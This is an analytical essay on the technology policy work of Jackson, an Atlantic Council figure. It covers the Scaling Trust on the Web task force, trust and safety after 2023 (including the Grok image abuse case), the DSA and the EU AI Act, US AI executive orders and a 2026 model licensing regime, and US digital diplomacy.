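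Jackson started the project and supervised the programme that housed it, but Duffy led the work. The Atlantic Council's president said at the launch of the final report that Jackson had "initiated this task force", and Duffy thanked her for guidance and support. DFRLab is the listed author of the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023). Duffy presented the findings as the group's collective view rather than the opinion of any one member, so individual findings may not reflect Jackson's own position.

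The task force began from broad agreement that harms that exist offline will also occur online and that a free society has to accept some of them, a limit that Jackson's Senate testimony had left largely unstated. Its members also broadly agreed that companies' choices about design, policy and revenue can reduce or worsen those harms, and that people who already face discrimination suffer most when companies ignore this. This second point is close to Jackson's account of how business models shape platforms.

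Much of the report concerns trust and safety, the work of preventing and handling abuse of a company's products. Its practitioners had worked inside companies for more than a decade, mostly out of public view. By 2023 they were forming professional groups that outsiders could learn from. The task force wanted to help them become an independent profession, as cybersecurity specialists had done. Members did not agree that trust and safety was a sufficient basis for designing online spaces.

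The task force made five groups of recommendations:

- correct market failures and weak incentives
- speed up the growth of trust and safety as an independent profession
- share knowledge between industries and disciplines
- protect the conditions that people need to build more trustworthy online spaces
- pay for research on future problems

It addressed these mainly to philanthropic foundations, which could act quickly. Foundations can pay for shared software, training and research but cannot make a company use the results. The task force expected industry to be unable or unwilling to solve the core problems, so its plan depended on regulation such as the DSA to give companies a reason to take part.

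The task force expected generative AI to change existing harms and create new ones. It grouped the technology with two others that were changing online spaces: immersive environments and federated networks such as Mastodon, where many independent operators run connected servers. At the launch, Duffy said that "we are not dealing with new problems" but with new speed and scale, according to the Atlantic Council's transcript. An annex combined a forecast of generative AI's effects on trust and safety with lessons from cybersecurity, another field in which attackers and defenders use many of the same tools. A launch panel discussed whether generative AI would be a "friend or foe" to trust and safety. Jackson moderated a different panel, on national security.

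### Trust and safety since 2023

The trust and safety profession, which the task force hoped to strengthen, has weakened inside the large American platforms. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users. Before the November 2026 midterms, *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that platforms had scaled back both fact-checking and trust and safety teams in favour of crowdsourced and automated systems. ISD, one of Jackson's partners in the 2021 transparency coalition, accepts that such systems can cover far more material but considers them untested as the main form of oversight in a fast-moving election.

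The most serious failure involved Grok, the chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have it undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. She cites reporting that Grok, which had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of 2025, had a safety team of two or three people for most of that year.

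X had published three annual risk assessments under the DSA, and none had considered Grok. One had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, concludes that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The case exposes a weakness in the DSA, which relies on companies to assess their own risks, because a company can leave out its riskiest product. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not announced a decision by early December.

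Regulators have fewer doubts about the DSA's scope when they designate a chatbot in its own right. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

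In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many independent researchers used to follow public posts, and Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory after lawsuits and congressional inquiries. In December 2025 the US government imposed entry bans on Breton and the leaders of several European and British organisations that study or campaign against online abuse, accusing them of promoting censorship.

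European law gives researchers stronger rights to platform data than US law does, but companies still make those rights hard to use. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that burdensome procedures at Meta and TikTok often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In the United States, giving researchers access is still voluntary for companies, as it was when Jackson testified.

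### Generative AI and elections

Jackson has said little publicly about generative AI and elections. In her speech at the launch of the task force's report, she warned that technology was changing faster than governments could set standards, but she mentioned neither subject. Her 2021 testimony, which distinguished between speech and reach, suggests she would think an easily made fake matters mainly if a platform spreads it.

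The 2024 elections gave that view some support. In January a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in automated calls telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Such cases were rarer than many had predicted. Meta said that AI-generated material made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation on politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. The company had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only a fraction of what circulates.

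The most serious European case concerned how content was distributed. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the round's winner, Călin Georgescu. The European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data and opened proceedings over its recommender system and its handling of political advertising. TikTok still faced a possible fine in October 2026, according to *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* (2026).

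By 2026 the distinction between speech and reach had become harder to apply. ISD describes that year's midterms as the first US election with AI built into every major social media platform, including chatbots, image generators and moderation systems. When a voter asks a platform's own chatbot about a candidate, the company's system both writes and delivers the answer, with no outside speaker involved. ISD assessed the platforms' preparation before the vote, so it did not measure AI's influence. It found that platforms had disclosed little about how they tested these features or how far AI had replaced human reviewers, and that researchers had little or no access to check.

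## AI rules and US technology diplomacy

Jackson published two comments on general rules for AI, both in the Atlantic Council's collections of expert reactions. She wrote about President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 and about the political agreement on the EU's AI Act that December. Each comment is a few paragraphs long, so they show what she looked for in a measure rather than a full position on AI.

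### Biden's executive order

Biden issued the order on 30 October 2023, two days before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. He directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for testing AI models. He also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government.

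In Brookie, Whitman and colleagues' *What does Biden’s new executive order mean for the future of AI?*, Jackson acknowledged that the Biden administration was trying to "make its mark in a crowded space". Its earlier measures, including voluntary commitments from large AI companies, had already shaped the American position in the G7, which released a code of conduct for AI that same morning. But she considered the executive order "more than just posturing" because every agency now had to examine where AI fell within its own jurisdiction. She called this a major step towards a sectoral approach, in which the agencies that already oversee each field govern the use of AI there.

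Under this approach, financial regulators would deal with the loan software in Jackson's Senate example, and health regulators with software that diagnoses patients. The agencies know their industries and can use laws they already enforce. Jackson had leaned toward this approach in 2021, when she told senators that the FTC could not do everything and that the communications and consumer finance regulators had significant roles. But she had also warned that only special interests and the largest companies benefit from "a patchwork approach". Sectoral regulation easily becomes a patchwork without a coordinator, a role the White House technology lead she wanted would have filled. It also works poorly for general-purpose models, because a bank, a hospital and a school may all use the same model while none of their regulators oversees the company that built it.

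Jackson also saw "plenty of hooks for meaningful action" in the order's references to data privacy and its call for Congress to legislate. Other contributors were more doubtful. Steven Tiell, a data ethics specialist, called the order "vaporware", the software industry's word for a product that a company announces but may never release. He also said, in an objection close to Jackson's, that the order had dropped notice, redress and transparency in favour of managing risk, whereas the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had started from people's rights. This was an overstatement, because the full text directed agencies to notify people when government AI affected their rights and to offer remedies for adverse decisions. But these protections covered only the government's use of AI, so someone refused a loan by a private bank gained no new right.

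Lloyd Whitman, a former White House science official, warned that the order could not exceed agencies' existing powers and budgets, and that a later president could revoke the agencies' actions under it. Frances Burwell, a specialist on Europe, found the order's aims remarkably similar to those of the AI Act. But the EU could impose large fines, while Biden was relying on the federal government's influence as a customer. She still thought the experiment was worthwhile.

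Whitman was right. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes how the new administration treated deregulation as essential to American leadership in AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Congress was still debating a general privacy law in 2026.

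Some of the work inside agencies outlasted the order. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new guidance that kept agencies' chief AI officers and required minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. These safeguards, like the protections Tiell overlooked, apply to the government's own AI.

The strongest federal action on private AI companies has since come from outside the sectoral approach. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.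 Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Maia Hamin, another contributor in 2023, had hoped that Biden's order would lead to testing before release without waiting for Congress. The government now has a similar system, but it uses different powers and has given little public explanation. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The system offers little of the legislation or outside expert involvement that Jackson had wanted.

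Companies can still challenge the executive branch in court. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, though that dispute was not about model releases.

### The European AI Act

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, weeks before the public could read the final text. In Burwell, Brookie and colleagues' *The EU made a deal on AI rules*, Jackson therefore recommended "a bit of skepticism" about definitive judgments. She advised readers to watch the DSA and its companion law on competition, the Digital Markets Act, more closely. Both laws already applied to some uses of AI, such as the algorithms on social media and shopping sites. She expected their rules on transparency and data access to set a global standard and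 to influence the AI Act.

Her advice to watch the DSA has proved sound. Burwell pointed out that, despite the fears of some American companies, negotiators had not classed social media recommender systems as high-risk AI, so the DSA remained the main European law on how platforms rank posts. The Commission has since applied it to chatbots too, designating ChatGPT in August 2026.

Jackson was only partly right about transparency. The AI Act uses the DSA's idea of systemic risk. A very large platform that builds a general-purpose model into its service can generally meet the corresponding AI Act duties through its DSA risk assessment, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA does not cover. But the AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's right for vetted researchers to obtain internal data. Developers must publish a summary of each model's training material, and regulators can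 demand much more, but a university researcher still needs the developer's permission to examine a model's internal workings.

Burwell's contrast between an order and an enforceable law also remains accurate, though parts of the law have been delayed. Companies originally had until August 2026 to meet most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing. Fuelle and Lang report that 44 European chief executives had called for a delay by mid-2025. An amendment in July 2026 moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so a European in the position of Jackson's loan applicant must wait until December 2027 for the Act's protection.

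The EU did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Trump could end Biden's order on his own, but amending the Act required agreement between Europe's governments and Parliament, and they left much of it in place.

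Jackson ended her comment on the AI Act by writing that the United States needed comprehensive privacy or data protection laws "to even have a shot at meaningfully engaging" with this kind of regulation. As she had noted in October, American officials had helped shape the G7's code of conduct without such a law. But companies could ignore that code without penalty, and the United States had no comparable binding law to offer as an alternative to Europe's.

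### Missing rules as a foreign policy weakness

In her 2021 testimony, Jackson called the lack of clear rules at home "a foreign policy weakness and a national security threat". Technology companies operate across borders and adapt to whatever governments require. If Congress sets no rules, American companies and their users are subject to other countries' rules. Governments from Brazil to Kenya had followed Europe's example on data protection, and the United States had no law of its own for them to copy.

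Some of the laws that worried her came from democracies. Australia required platforms to remove certain harmful material within 24 hours of a complaint, and Britain and Canada were considering making platforms monitor vaguely defined "harmful" speech. India had made companies' local employees criminally liable if their employers refused takedown orders. Russia used a similar threat in 2021 to make Google and Apple remove an opposition party's app. She argued that when democracies pass such laws, they help authoritarian governments justify their own.

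China was also investing billions of dollars in digital infrastructure abroad through its Digital Silk Road, and Jackson saw "nothing similar emerging from the world's democracies". She feared that many people would first go online through equipment and services from companies willing to support authoritarian governments.

She also pointed to the bodies that set technical standards. A senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, chaired the committee on AI at the International Organization for Standardization. A Russian and an American were competing to lead the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

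Neither example shows that the United States lost influence because it lacked domestic laws. The American National Standards Institute ran the AI committee's secretariat, so the chairman's employer is weak evidence of Chinese control. In 2022 the American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won the ITU election by 139 votes to 25, although Congress had still not passed a privacy law. Having such a law does not make a country freer either, since China's privacy law had taken effect a few weeks before Jackson testified. Her argument is stronger about models for legislation, because American diplomats cannot recommend an American law that Congress has not passed.

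### The Summit for Democracy

Jackson testified on the day Biden opened his first Summit for Democracy, an online meeting to which he had invited more than 100 governments. A month earlier, she and Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland, had advised him in the Atlantic Council's *How to get Biden's democracy summit right* (2021) to worry less about the guest list than about what governments promised and whether they kept those promises.

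Biden had asked governments to propose their own reforms and report back a year later. Fried and Jackson compared this to the Helsinki process of the 1970s, in which the Soviet Union and its allies signed human rights commitments that dissidents later used against them. They wanted activists to have a real part in setting the commitments and the United States to deal with its own failings, including voter suppression.

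Fried and Jackson thought the plans for technology were underdeveloped. Governments gain leverage to demand censorship or surveillance when they require companies to store data locally and employ staff whom the government can prosecute. Fried and Jackson hoped that common democratic standards would give companies a reason to resist such demands. These standards might be informal at first and later become models for binding ones.

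The summit produced less than they had hoped. A critic at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme that studies foreign interference, called the summit's organisation opaque and said that many countries' commitments lacked substance. Civil society had only a limited role in the main events.

Spyware was a partial exception. Fried and Jackson had seen an opportunity for joint action after the United States blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli company that sold spyware to governments. At the second summit, in March 2023, the United States and ten other governments agreed to counter the misuse of spyware. American diplomats were still pursuing agreements on it in April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). Unlike a general declaration about technology and democracy, this work gave officials a specific product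 to restrict.

### The Freedom Online Coalition

Fried and Jackson suggested that the summit could pass some of its work to the Freedom Online Coalition, but also counted it among several "languishing" organisations. Jackson and two colleagues examined the reasons a year later in DFRLab's *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022). Governments founded the Coalition in 2011 to coordinate their diplomacy when other states censored or cut off the internet. The paper called the Coalition a "conceptually important body with disappointing impact".

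The Coalition's lack of legal status and dedicated funding was one problem. Its support unit had a budget of just over $625,000 in 2022. A different country took the chair each year, which made longer projects difficult.

Members also disagreed about criticising other governments by name. The Coalition as a whole had done so only once, when it condemned a Vietnamese internet decree in 2013, and the statement caused considerable argument inside the group. In 2022 Canada, then the chair, issued its own statement condemning Russian disinformation about Ukraine, and nineteen members signed it. Canada also introduced a procedure that let willing members criticise a country without binding the rest.

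Members found it even harder to criticise each other. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 damaged the Coalition's credibility, and some outside partners lost faith when members did little with a working group's recommendations. The Coalition could expel a member for violating its principles, but it had never done so, and a single objection could block an expulsion.

The United States took the chair of the Coalition in 2023. At an Atlantic Council event that March, Jackson introduced the deputy secretary of state, who set out American plans (DFRLab, *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities as it takes the helm*, 2023). Estonia represented the Coalition at a UN event in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Governance & Multistakeholder Cooperation for WSIS+20* (2025). In January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international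 organisations, including the Coalition. The Coalition continues without the United States, a founding member whose grant paid for its first secretariat.

### Digital solidarity and the Geneva forum

Jackson had welcomed plans for a State Department bureau for technology diplomacy in both her testimony and her article with Fried. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in 2022, and in May 2024 the department published its first international strategy for the field. The strategy's central idea was "digital solidarity", meaning that allies and partners should build up their technology and protect rights together.

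Jackson was one of 11 contributors to the Atlantic Council's annotated edition of the *International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024). In his introduction, Graham Brookie praised the strategy for explicitly connecting how the United States governs technology at home with how it acts abroad, a connection Jackson had also urged senators to make. He also cautioned that the document described goals more than results.

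Three weeks later Jackson spoke in Geneva at the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, an ITU meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss the internet and development. A moderator asked what was missing from efforts to connect the roughly one third of humanity still offline. In *Remarks at the International Telecommunication Union’s World Summit on the Information Society* (Jackson, 2024), she answered that "connection itself is not a goal" and that what matters is whether people can use it to speak, organise and do business freely.

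Citing the advocacy group Freedom House, she said that only 17 percent of internet users lived in countries where people could use the internet freely. She named Iran's government as one of the most repressive while an Iranian deputy minister sat on the same panel. But she added that democracies sometimes used similar tactics, especially around elections.

Jackson asked for new ways to finance connections in remote places, protection of users' rights, open technical standards and a network whose rules no single government could dictate. She also wanted communities to have a say in the rules for their own access. Countries were then negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, and DFRLab feared that some of their proposals would duplicate existing forums and weaken the role of non-governmental participants. The main UN forum open to both governments and these participants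 is the Internet Governance Forum. The UN General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025, but its participants still cannot make binding decisions there.

Jackson also warned in Geneva that dominance by "any single company or country's technology" leads to exploitation. The American leadership she had requested in 2021 therefore meant Washington helping to write common rules, not everyone depending on American products. Governments outside the West may still doubt this distinction, since she and her co-authors had found that the Freedom Online Coalition remained largely Western.

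### The State Department since 2025

In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio moved the cyber bureau from the deputy secretary's office to the department's economic wing. Its head would report to an under secretary, which Cybersecurity Dive described as a demotion. Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that first proposed the bureau, told Nextgov/FCW that focusing on economic issues would weaken its authority on national security and contradict the law. Just Security (2025) reported that Rubio also abolished the post of under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights. The holder of that post had overseen the bureau where Jackson was once chief of staff.

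The reorganisation split the cyber bureau's work among three entities and reduced its staff. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady as the second ambassador for cyber and digital policy, after a vacancy of more than a year and a half. Matishak (2026) wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that it was unclear how much influence Cassady would have. One of the three entities, the Bureau of Emerging Threats, works on cyberattacks and hostile uses of AI by countries such as Iran and China, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. The department has therefore kept much of its security work on technology while giving less emphasis to human rights.

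### Exporting American AI

Jackson was worried about competition with China and complained in 2021 that democracies had no equivalent of its Digital Silk Road. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 responds directly to that complaint. It called for fewer regulations at home and for companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Countries that want AI will buy it from someone, and the supplier gains influence over how they use it. If rules at home delay American companies, customers may build their systems on Chinese technology and find it expensive to switch.

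Several of her former colleagues assessed the plan in a collection by Brookie, Herr and others. Nitansha Bansal welcomed the plan's attention to the whole supply chain and to open models, which others can download and adapt. Bansal and Ananya Kumar also argued that American diplomacy could keep markets open and protect companies from conflicting national rules.

Others doubted that allies would accept the offer on these terms. Raul Brens Jr. called it a "buy American, trust American" model that would have little appeal for countries that had invested in their own AI rules. Trisha Ray noted that American export controls restrict the same technology the government wants to sell. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave foreign customers another reason to worry about relying on products that Washington can withdraw. Trey Herr pointed out that the plan called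 for countering China in standards bodies just after layoffs had closed the State Department office responsible for that work.

The export policy also faces resistance over data. On 23 November 2026, Rubio told diplomats to oppose foreign rules that could exclude American cloud companies from government contracts, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026). Foreign governments object to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand certain records from US companies even when the data is stored abroad. The privacy law Jackson proposed might lead foreign customers to trust American companies more, but it would not settle this dispute unless Congress also limited what the government can demand.
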